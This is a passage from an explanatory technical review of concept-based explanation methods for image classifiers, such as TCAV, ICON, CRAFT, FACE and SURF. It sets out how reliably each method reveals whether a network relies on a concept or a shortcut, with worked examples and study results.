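A high concept score is a good reason to suspect that a model relies on a concept, but correlations in the example images can produce the same score. Janizek and colleagues ruled out this explanation for biopsy ink by drawing dots on pictures of skin and recording how the model's answers changed. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether the concept affects the output or is only correlated with something that does.

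Decodability is the weakest evidence, because a network carries a lot of information that never reaches its output. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured this information in networks trained to predict a yes-or-no label from simple generated pictures. Thirteen of the concepts affected the pictures but had nothing to do with the label. Of the variation in activations that came from known features, these concepts accounted for 72% to 84% two layers before the logit, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. A probe on the earlier layer could therefore have decoded concepts that later layers mostly removed.

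TCAV gives some evidence of reliance because it uses the gradient of the logit. If the later layers ignore a concept, moving the activations along its true direction doesn't change the logit, so the directional derivative is zero. But a TCAV score can be high even when the concept's effect is negligible, and the gradient can miss a concept whose effect on the logit has levelled off. The derivative is also taken along the vector that the analyst computed, which may not represent only the intended concept.

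### A score inherited from another concept

Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to dry grass. The zebra logit is twice the stripe activation, so its gradient is (2, 0) for every image and the grass activation has no effect on it. An analyst collects pictures of dry grass, many of which also contain zebras. Compared with random pictures, the grass pictures average 0.6 higher on the stripe activation and 0.8 higher on the grass activation. The CAV for grass, computed as a difference of means, is therefore (0.6, 0.8).

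| Concept and example pictures | CAV | Sensitivity of the zebra logit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Grass, many pictures with zebras | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Grass, no pictures with zebras | (0, 1) | 0 |

With the second set of pictures, the TCAV score for grass is 1, the same as for stripes, even though repainting the grass would not change the logit. The significance test will not detect this, because the zebras are in the grass pictures, which are the same in every run. Using the size of the sensitivity instead of its sign would help only a little, since 1.2 is still more than half of 2.

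Leaving out the pictures with zebras solves the problem here, but an analyst has to know about the overlap and have enough pictures without it. Rane and colleagues describe a harder case in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. Erogullari and colleagues found that the CAVs for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction. When they steered an image generator along the "necktie" direction, it also added facial hair such as moustaches.

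### Splitting a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues argue that these errors come from scoring one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together and divides up the variance of a layer's activations, which is how much the activations differ from image to image. It needs a set of audit images with a label for every concept and for the outcome, the property that the model was trained to predict. Each concept receives a share of the variance, and

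sum of the shares + unexplained share = 1

where the sum includes a share for the outcome.

ICON first puts all the activations and labels on a common scale. It then uses partial least squares, a statistical method for relating two large sets of variables. This finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(Hu, Cv)

H is the table of activations for all the images, C is the table of labels, and u and v are lists of weights, each scaled to length one. ICON subtracts from both tables what this pair of lists accounts for, then looks for another pair in what remains. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.

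The second step divides each pair's variance among the original concepts. ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets only the variance that the concepts before it could not explain.

For example, suppose that stripes and grass have a correlation of 0.6 across the audit images and that the zebra logit follows stripes exactly. On its own, grass can explain 0.6² = 36% of the logit's variance, although the model doesn't use grass. ICON enters stripes first because they have the larger weight. Stripes explain all the variance, so ICON attributes none to grass.

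The order matters because the variance that two correlated concepts share can be divided between them in more than one way. Suppose the logit is instead the stripe value plus 0.9 times the grass value, with both values on the same scale. ICON would enter stripes first and give them 82% of the variance, leaving 18% for grass, although the logit depends on both almost equally. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false positives when screening a model. But ICON can understate a shortcut that is correlated with something the model relies on slightly more.

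### Testing ICON against known answers

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on generated pictures in which they controlled the position, colour and intensity of different shapes. Of the 100 concepts they defined, only 15 affected the picture. Thirteen of these were irrelevant to the label, and two also influenced it. The other 85 had no effect on the picture, so their true importance was zero, though many were correlated with one of the 15. The true importance of each of the 15 was the share of a layer's variance that varying the concept would cause.

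They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, using 500 audit images and 30 of the concepts for each network. The seven methods were a linear probe, two versions of TCAV and four standard measures of importance in regression. After scaling each method's scores to add up to one, they measured the error as

½ × Σ |true importance − estimated importance|

An error of 0 means every share is correct, and an error of 0.34 means 34% of the total importance went to the wrong concepts.

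| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The probe and TCAV scores do not measure shares of variance, so some of their error comes from the difference in scale. This doesn't affect the comparison in the table, because the best competitor in each row was a regression measure. At the logit, the regression measure partial R² was slightly better than ICON. It counts, for each concept, only the variance that no other concept can explain, and it works well when the layer is a single number. One layer earlier, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON, whose error levelled off at about 250 images.

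The probe's errors grew with the correlations in the audit images. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's probe score became 8 to 12 times as high, while its ICON score became at most 1.2 times as high. ICON still makes considerable errors, particularly two layers before the logit, where it misplaces about a third of the importance.

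For the test on skin-cancer classifiers, Rane and colleagues made versions of a dataset with a microscope-lens artifact inserted into 0% to 90% of the melanoma photographs, and trained a VGG-16 network on each version. The more often the artifact accompanied melanoma, the more the network depended on it. At 90%, the network's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher on images with the artifact inserted than on the originals. ICON's score for the artifact at the logits rose from about 0% to 43% of the variance that the listed concepts and classes explained.

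They then kept the network that had never seen the artifact and changed only the audit images, varying the correlation between the artifact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers every time, while the linear probe's share rose with the correlation and reached 12%. This rise would be expected from a probe, because a network that recognises melanoma has activations that predict melanoma, and those activations also predict the artifact if nearly all the melanoma images contain it.

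ICON found the artifact in the early layers of this network too, as it should have, since the artifact was visible in the images. In the clean network, the artifact disappeared over the last few layers, but in a network trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma images, it kept a large share up to the logits. Following a concept through the layers therefore gives better evidence of whether a network relies on it than a score from one layer does.

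Rane and colleagues assumed that the correct score for the clean network was zero, because it could not have learned an artifact that was missing from its training data. That is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can still affect a network's output. They could have tested this directly by inserting the artifact into individual pictures and recording the logits. The experiment with increasing shortcut strength used audit images in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma was only 0.30, so it doesn't show whether ICON would detect a shortcut that nearly always accompanies the disease. In that case, the outcome might absorb the variance it shares with the shortcut.

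### ICON on brain scans

Rane and colleagues also tested two models that analyse brain scans, without knowing in advance which concepts the models relied on. One model distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. At the model's output, ICON gave a larger share to sex than to any other concept and almost nothing to binge drinking. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to binge drinking and several health-related concepts as well. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Like ROAR, this tests a new network instead of the original, but it is strong evidence that most of the original model's 10-point margin over guessing came from the correlation between sex and binge drinking.

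The other model predicted a person's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex, while ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined. To find out which ranking was right, the researchers ran two further tests on eight concepts that the two methods had ranked highly.

The first test compared the model's error on a group of people for whom a concept was correlated with age and a group for whom it wasn't. A model that used the concept as a substitute for age should do worse on the second group. For the six concepts that allowed this comparison, the average error differed between the groups by no more than 0.07 years. The second test checked for remaining dependence between the prediction and a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It found three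 small dependencies, involving the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. Neither test gave evidence that the model relied on the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly, though the first could not be run for employment status.

### What a share of variance leaves open

Explained variance alone does not test causation, and Rane and colleagues say that the concepts ICON finds need to be checked with targeted experiments. At an internal layer, a large share of explained variance means the activations vary with the concept, but later layers may discard it. At the logit, a large share means the output varies with the concept in ways that the stronger listed concepts do not explain. The cause could still be an unlisted property that tends to occur with the concept, such as a camera setting used mainly for one group of patients.

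ICON does report how much the list leaves unexplained. The unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks, and about 42% to 55% at the logits of the two networks that the paper examines in detail. The 43% for the artifact was therefore a share of the explained part only. The unexplained part may come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts that the network encodes in a form too complex for a linear method to detect, and ICON does not show which.

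### The pictures behind the concept

Every concept score also depends on the probe dataset, the labelled pictures that define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of changing this dataset while keeping the model the same. They used two popular collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain a single network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

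Researchers testing TCAV computed two concept activation vectors (CAVs) for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two image collections. Most of these vectors were good at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "ceiling" the similarity was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly below zero.

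| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | Quality of the Pascal vector | Quality of the ADE20k vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.02 | 83 | 93 |
| Bag | 0.01 | 75 | 79 |
| Pole | 0.06 | 79 | 89 |
| Box | 0.09 | 80 | 83 |
| Ceiling | 0.27 | 93 | 97 |

Quality is the percentage of cases in which a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows that how well a concept can be decoded is a poor guide to whether two analysts have found the same direction. The comparison covers only the vectors, not the TCAV scores. Two quite different vectors can both give a positive sensitivity, so the scores may agree more often than the directions do.

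Explanations by other methods also changed with the probe dataset. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels, and it labelled one unit a pool table detector with ADE20k but a horse detector with Pascal. A simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the concepts present in a picture, explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but by toys and roads with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents are responsible, since dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend a probe dataset similar to the model's training data, though few datasets have the necessary labels.

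Scores can also vary within one dataset. In the skin-cancer test by Rane and colleagues, the standard TCAV measure assigned a timestamp anywhere from 0.5% to 11% of the importance when the audit images changed slightly, although the training images contained no timestamps. They also cite earlier work in which the same concept received inconsistent scores at adjacent layers. Some variation between layers is legitimate, because a network can encode a concept early and discard it later, but a concept that appears, vanishes and reappears suggests that the vectors are unreliable. Choosing only the layer with the highest score would hide this inconsistency.

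Scores for concepts that barely affect the logit also vary with the random comparison pictures. Repeating the calculation with new random sets reveals this instability, but it doesn't test the concept pictures. Brown and Kvinge found in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that altered concept pictures can make an irrelevant concept appear important or an important one appear irrelevant, and that ordinary noise in the pictures also shifts the scores. An auditor should therefore record where the concept pictures came from and repeat important tests with an independent set.

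### Concepts that are harder than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this was plausible by comparing how well models could learn the concepts and the classes. They used average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the right pictures first, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and the five concepts most important to its explanation all scored lower: 39.9 for toilet, 18.8 for shower, 12.6 for countertop, 11.1 for bathtub and 9.6 for screen door.

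Concepts were also harder to learn than classes more generally. The median was 7.6 for the concepts in the Broden dataset and 37.5 for the scene classes they are often used to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3 for attributes and 65.9 for species. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

This comparison favours the classes somewhat, because the scene network learned its features while training on the scenes, whereas the concepts had only a linear classifier on features from a network trained on ImageNet. But using features from a scene network made no significant difference, so the choice of features is not the main reason the concepts were harder to learn. A network might still use a weak bathtub signal together with many others, even if it cannot recognise bathtubs reliably. Low learnability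 is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it does not prove the explanation wrong.

Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts they saw in a picture and then guess which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses of the model's output |
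|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures, no concepts | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concept explanations were barely more helpful than ten example pictures for each class, and they took longer to use. When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and people who debug models professionally might accept longer lists. The study tested how usable the explanations were, not how faithful they were. Still, the preference for short lists conflicts in practice with Rane and colleagues' recommendation to supply ICON with every available concept. An auditor can resolve this by analysing the full list and showing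 people only the few concepts with a substantial share.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each concept on a list and then uses the scores to predict the class. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adapts an existing network by keeping its earlier layers fixed and adding a concept layer and a new final classifier. Although the class prediction uses only these scores, the model may not rely on the named concepts, because the scores may not represent them.

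Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the trained concept layer with random numbers and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose as they added more random "concepts". Models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a concept layer has learned its concepts.

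The reason is that random mixtures can preserve the original activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the zebra logit is 3a₁ + a₂. A random concept layer might compute

"striped" = 2a₁ + a₂

"hooved" = a₁ + a₂

The final classifier can recover the original logit exactly as 2 × "striped" − "hooved", even though neither score has anything to do with stripes or hooves. It would classify every picture as before, but the explanation would be that stripes count as evidence for a zebra and hooves as evidence against it.

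This example has as many concepts as activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer concepts can be enough, because a network's activations for real images tend to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer. If the activations lie exactly on a flat surface with m dimensions, m random concepts are generally enough to reconstruct them.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reach a similar conclusion by giving the concept layer irrelevant names. Their models scored over 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet when the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs". They point out that in many recent designs both the concept layer and the final classifier are linear. The class scores are then

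V(Wa) = (VW)a

where a holds the activations, W is the concept layer and V is the final classifier. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so training can produce nearly the same classifier whatever the concepts are.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues make the concept layer non-linear by putting a ReLU between two linear steps. Using irrelevant concepts then lowers accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points on the same images. Because accuracy now depends on the choice of concepts, it is a more useful check, but it still doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models need further testing for class information hidden in the concept scores.

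A better test bypasses the trained final classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues used drawings of simple shapes, where a known rule determines the class from colour, shape and texture. They applied this rule to the concept scores and compared its accuracy with that of the trained classifier. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the rule should be just as accurate.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
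|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of a visibly different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO is a model that finds objects in a picture from a written description. Guessing would give about 3%, so with its labels the concept scores were almost useless under the correct rule, yet the trained classifier made practically no mistakes. The third row shows that random labelling errors do little harm because they average out during training, but systematic errors don't average out, for example when a model labels a boat wherever there is water. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and may do better on those than on geometric shapes against a white background.

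The second row is another case of the probe-dataset problem, which Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a way to detect. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept pictures from those of the task pictures. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less we should trust the concept layer on the task. In their experiments, this measure correlated with the actual concept errors at more than 0.9, and it requires no concept labels for the task pictures.

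Concepts can also score high on real photographs that don't show them. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) ranked the concepts in post-hoc concept bottleneck models for bird species by their contribution to each prediction. The top concept was present in only 49% of the test pictures, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For one picture of an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

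This measure is somewhat strict, because a concept can contribute by being absent. For example, a low score for "white throat" combined with a negative weight would be sensible evidence for a black-throated bird. But an explanation that lists only the name "white throat" would mislead readers.

Aysel and colleagues also mapped where in the image each concept score came from. Even when they counted the most active half of the image as the concept's location, the centre of the relevant body part fell inside that half for only 59% of the top-ranked concepts. For "grey leg", the highlighted area in one image covered the bird's whole body.

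## Can concepts be discovered automatically and located in the image?

TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody chose, and its score doesn't show where in the image a concept appears. Researchers have tackled the first problem by searching a network's activations for concepts without labels, and the second by drawing a separate heatmap for each concept. A discovered concept is at first only a group of image patches or a direction in activation space, so a person usually has to look at examples and name it.

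### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced automatic concept-based explanations (ACE) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE cuts images of one class into segments of similar pixels at several resolutions, so the segments range from small patches to large parts of the scene. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with a constant value, and records the activations at one layer. It then clusters segments with similar activations, and each cluster is a candidate concept. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that the cluster's centre can serve as the CAV. TCAV then scores the clusters and filters out meaningless ones.

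*ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool built on ACE. For each class, it takes 50 images by default, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten concepts. For zebras, one group might contain striped patches and another dry grass, even if nobody suspected that grass mattered. But a grass group doesn't show that the classifier relies on grass, because zebra photographs share a background whether or not the classifier uses it. Evidence of reliance has to come from the TCAV step and is subject to that method's weaknesses.

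Fel, Picard and colleagues list further problems in *CRAFT* (2023). Each segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows both stripes and grass. The filler around a segment can affect its activations, and the step that discards outliers may lose information. The user also has to choose the layer.

### Splitting activations into parts

In ICE, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replace clustering with non-negative matrix factorization. This method writes each list of activations as a sum of a few shared directions, in amounts that cannot be negative. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are 5 and 2 for a patch of a zebra photograph. With the concept directions (1, 1) and (1, 0), the factorization is

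(5, 2) = 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, 0)

The patch therefore contains 2 units of the first concept, A, and 3 units of the second, B. Clustering would have had to assign the whole patch to one of them. For many patches at once, the factorization is

A ≈ UWᵀ

where each row of the table A holds one patch's activations, U holds the amounts, and W holds the directions. The software searches for tables U and W without negative entries that make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. Because the amounts cannot be negative, concepts can only add to each other and never cancel out, which tends to produce parts that people recognise. Zhang and colleagues report that this factorization gave more interpretable and more faithful concepts than the alternatives they tried, in both computational and human experiments.

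The result is generally not unique. The same patch can also be written as 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), or 5 units of one concept and 2 of another. Using many patches narrows the choice, but a good reconstruction still doesn't prove that the network itself divides its activations this way.

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, applies the factorization to rectangular crops instead of segments, so it needs no filler. It uses images that the network assigned to the class, including images it misclassified, because it aims to explain the network rather than the labels. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT splits it into finer concepts by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorizing their activations at an earlier layer. In one test, people had to identify which of five crops came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original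 concepts and 75% with the finer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Non-experts improved significantly, from 61% to 67%.

To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts of all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and calculates how much of the output's variance each concept causes, including through interactions with others. Suppose the zebra logit in the example is four times the second activation minus the first, or 4 × 2 − 5 = 3. One unit of concept A then raises the logit by 3, and one unit of concept B lowers it by 1. For this patch, CRAFT would assign 80% of the variance to A and 20% to B. Both shares are positive, so they do not show that B lowers the zebra logit.

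Sparse autoencoders perform a similar decomposition with a larger set of directions, called a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains on the activations of the network under study. It computes

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

a ≈ Dz

where a holds the activations, z holds the amounts, E and b are learned weights and constants, and the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large amounts in z, so each image uses only a few directions. The dictionary can have more directions than the layer has activations. A layer with two activations might have (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with each image using only one or two. One dictionary can serve all classes, whereas ICE and CRAFT find separate concepts for each class. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), describe sparse autoencoders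 as a promising method from research on language models that people have recently begun applying to vision.

### Reconstructing the prediction as well

A factorization can reproduce the activations closely and still change the prediction. Suppose one reconstruction of the activations (5, 2) is (6, 2) and another is (5, 1.5). The second is closer to the original, but it lowers the zebra logit from 3 to 1, while the first lowers it only to 2. The logit is more sensitive to the second activation, and the factorization does not depend on that sensitivity.

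Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, correct for this by adding a term to the quantity that the factorization minimises:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here h gives the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant λ sets how much weight the predictions get. FACE is a general method for extracting concepts and is not specific to faces.

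Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 network classified correctly and ran the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations. For one class, "train", the network classified only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions correctly, but all of FACE's. On ImageNet, the average divergence between the original and reconstructed predictions was 0.22 for FACE, 0.24 for CRAFT and 0.36 for ICE. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the values were 0.22, 0.40 and 0.47. FACE minimises this divergence, so we would expect it to have some advantage. A matching prediction also does not guarantee that the parts match the network's own computation.

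For a classifier of hair colour, CRAFT's top concept for "gray hair" showed hair, ICE's showed foreheads and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. They may be right, but the three methods factorized the same network and disagreed. Changing the hair colour in the photographs would have directly tested which result to believe. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

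### Concept scores for a single image

Integrated Gradients and TCAV have different strengths, and Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combine them in a score called integrated conceptual sensitivity. They follow a straight path from a baseline to the image in activation space and measure the average gradient in the direction of the CAV. The score for an image with activations a, a baseline with activations a′ and a CAV v is

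ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

The first factor is how far the image lies from the baseline in the concept's direction, and the second is how strongly the output responds to that direction on the path between them. With the activations (5, 2), a baseline of (0, 0) and a CAV of (0, 1), the score for the zebra logit is 2 × 4 = 8, although the logit is only 3. A second concept with the same CAV would also score 8. Concept scores therefore need not add up to the output, so this method lacks the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Schrouff and colleagues mainly explain probabilities, for which they rarely saw scores above 1.

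This score gives each concept one number per image and doesn't produce a heatmap. Its main advantage over TCAV is that it measures the size of an effect. In one test, a network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the bars' colour was irrelevant. TCAV still found a significant effect of colour in two of the network's three layers. The new score was close to zero for colour, about 50% for vertical bars and about −50% for horizontal ones.

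For the class "basketball", the TCAV scores were 0.85 for a gender concept and 0.91 for a race concept. The new scores for both concepts were no different from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, and the ball and the hoop had the largest effects. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra".

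| Explanation given | Participants | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Concept scores for the class | 28 | 65% |
| Concept scores for the class and for each picture | 23 | 82% |

The scores for individual pictures clearly helped participants, but perhaps partly because they revealed the network's answer. They are calculated from the network's zebra output, so they are all likely to be near zero when the network detects no zebra. Participants could have learned to read them as yes or no without understanding how the network used stripes. For pictures the network misclassified, the improvement was small and not significant. Some participants also questioned whether the list of concepts was complete.

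### A separate map for each concept

CRAFT produces heatmaps by applying an attribution method to the amount of a concept instead of to a class logit. For a "stripes" concept, the heatmap marks the pixels that determined how much of the concept CRAFT found in the image. CRAFT computes this amount by solving an optimisation problem, so Fel and colleagues worked out how to differentiate through the solution and pass gradients back to the pixels. The importance score, not the heatmap, addresses whether the concept affects the class.

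A network classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary attribution map could only mark part of the scene, whereas CRAFT produced separate maps for two concepts, one that looked like dirt and one that looked like the ski trousers people wear when clearing snow. These concepts plausibly explain the mistake, but a person chose the names "dirt" and "ski trousers" by interpreting example crops.

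Fel and colleagues tested the explanations on people who saw some of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new pictures. The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
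| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The maps clearly made the concepts more useful in the husky task, which involved a biased model. They made little difference in the leaf task, and no explanation helped in the fox task. Like the zebra study, this study measures usefulness, not faithfulness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the logit backwards through the network. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, extends this method by keeping the relevance of selected channels at a chosen layer and setting the rest to zero before continuing towards the pixels. Suppose a stripe channel has a relevance of 6 and a saddle channel has 2. The ordinary map combines all 8 units, while CRP can produce one map that distributes the 6 units for stripes and another that distributes the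 2 for saddles.

A CRP map shows which pixels contributed to the logit through the chosen channel, rather than where stripes occur. To help people interpret a channel, Achtibat and colleagues select the training images in which it was most relevant. They say CRP adds detail to the explanations of earlier attribution methods. This detail is useful if the channel corresponds to one concept, which they assume for simplicity. If the network spreads a concept over many channels, a map for one channel shows only part of it.

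De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start from a concept that the user defines with example images. They compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel. The concept map is then

heatmap = ReLU(Σ pₖAᵏ)

where pₖ is the weight and Aᵏ the feature map of channel k. This is the Grad-CAM formula with the CAV's weights in place of averaged gradients, so the map shows where the network detects the concept and is the same for every class. A second step estimates how much the concept contributed to a class. It applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps, keeps the positive attributions, and adds them up after weighting them by the channel's match with the concept and by the concept map. For an ox that a network mistook for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

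To test this, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each class had its own coloured letter tag, and the share of training images with a tag varied between networks from 0% to 100%. They then put a wrong tag on every test image and checked whether each network's predictions matched the object or the tag, to see which mattered more. The concept attributions largely agreed with these results. They were also near zero for the zebra tag in the network trained only on tagged images, which classified an image as a zebra whenever neither of the other two tags was present. TCAV, by contrast, gave similar scores to objects whose importance differed considerably between networks.

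This is better evidence than the two user studies because it compares the explanations with what the networks did when the pictures changed. But the accuracy on wrongly tagged images shows only which of two cues was stronger, not how much of the logit should be attributed to each. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out negative contributions in networks with several classes. For example, it would not show that a saddle counts against "zebra".

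ConEx, from Elisha and colleagues, does not require collecting example images. A language model suggests visual attributes for each class, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and requires the regions found to cover enough of the object. It computes a CAV from the segments, again as a difference of means, and uses it to produce a concept map. It then multiplies this map by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the channels matching the concept, so a region is bright only if it resembles the concept and contributed to the class. The final map sums these maps, giving more weight to concepts whose removal lowers the class probability most.

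On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 on insertion and 8.5 on deletion, against 58.0 and 9.5 for the best attribution method tested. The lead is small, and it is not fully independent evidence of faithfulness because ConEx weights its concepts by a kind of deletion test. Elisha and colleagues also tested ConEx on FunnyBirds, a benchmark with controlled changes to the parts of birds, where it again did slightly better than the alternatives. In a study with 58 participants, people matched a highlighted concept with the correct description 72% of the time for ConEx and 58% for ACE. The complete method works only for convolutional networks, because it still lacks a way to locate concepts in vision transformers.

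ConEx may also miss the shortcuts that an auditor most needs to find. A language model asked about horses would probably suggest manes and hooves, not a copyright tag, and the coverage requirement favours parts of the object over the background. A faithful explanation has to include any artifact the classifier relies on, yet Elisha and colleagues suggest that recognisable concepts may keep explanations from reflecting background artifacts.

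### Testing the whole explanation with SURF

Most of these methods give the user a list of concepts with an importance for each. Kumar and Ahuja ask whether this information is enough to work out the network's output. Their measure, SURF, predicts the logit of class i by multiplying the amount of each concept by its importance and adding up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k)

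In the zebra example, the amounts of concepts A and B are 2 and 3, and their effects on the logit are 3 and −1 per unit. SURF gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = 3, the correct logit, when these effects are used as the importances. Swapping the importances gives (−1) × 2 + 3 × 3 = 7, an error of 4.

An earlier measure, published with ICE, misses this error. It uses the amounts to reconstruct the activations (5, 2) and then runs the network's own final layer, which gives 3 again. The calculation doesn't use the importances, so changing them has no effect on the score. Another measure, published with a method called ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to reconstruct the activations and also ignores the importances. Kumar and Ahuja object that a person reading the explanation cannot do these calculations, so a good score is weak evidence that the explanation leads to the output. They also avoid deletion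 tests because of the off-distribution problem.

SURF measures errors over all classes, not only the predicted one. One metric is the average absolute error of the logits, and the other is the error of the probabilities:

½ × Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the one calculated from the explanation. If the network gives zebra 0.7, horse 0.2 and dog 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. The largest possible error is 1. Both metrics are needed because probabilities mostly reflect the leading classes, while the size of a logit error is hard to interpret by itself.

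To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation that was perfect by construction, using the final layer's weights as concepts and importances. They replaced the importances with random numbers, then did the same to the concepts. A sound measure should give zero error for the original explanation and a larger error after each replacement.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
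|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

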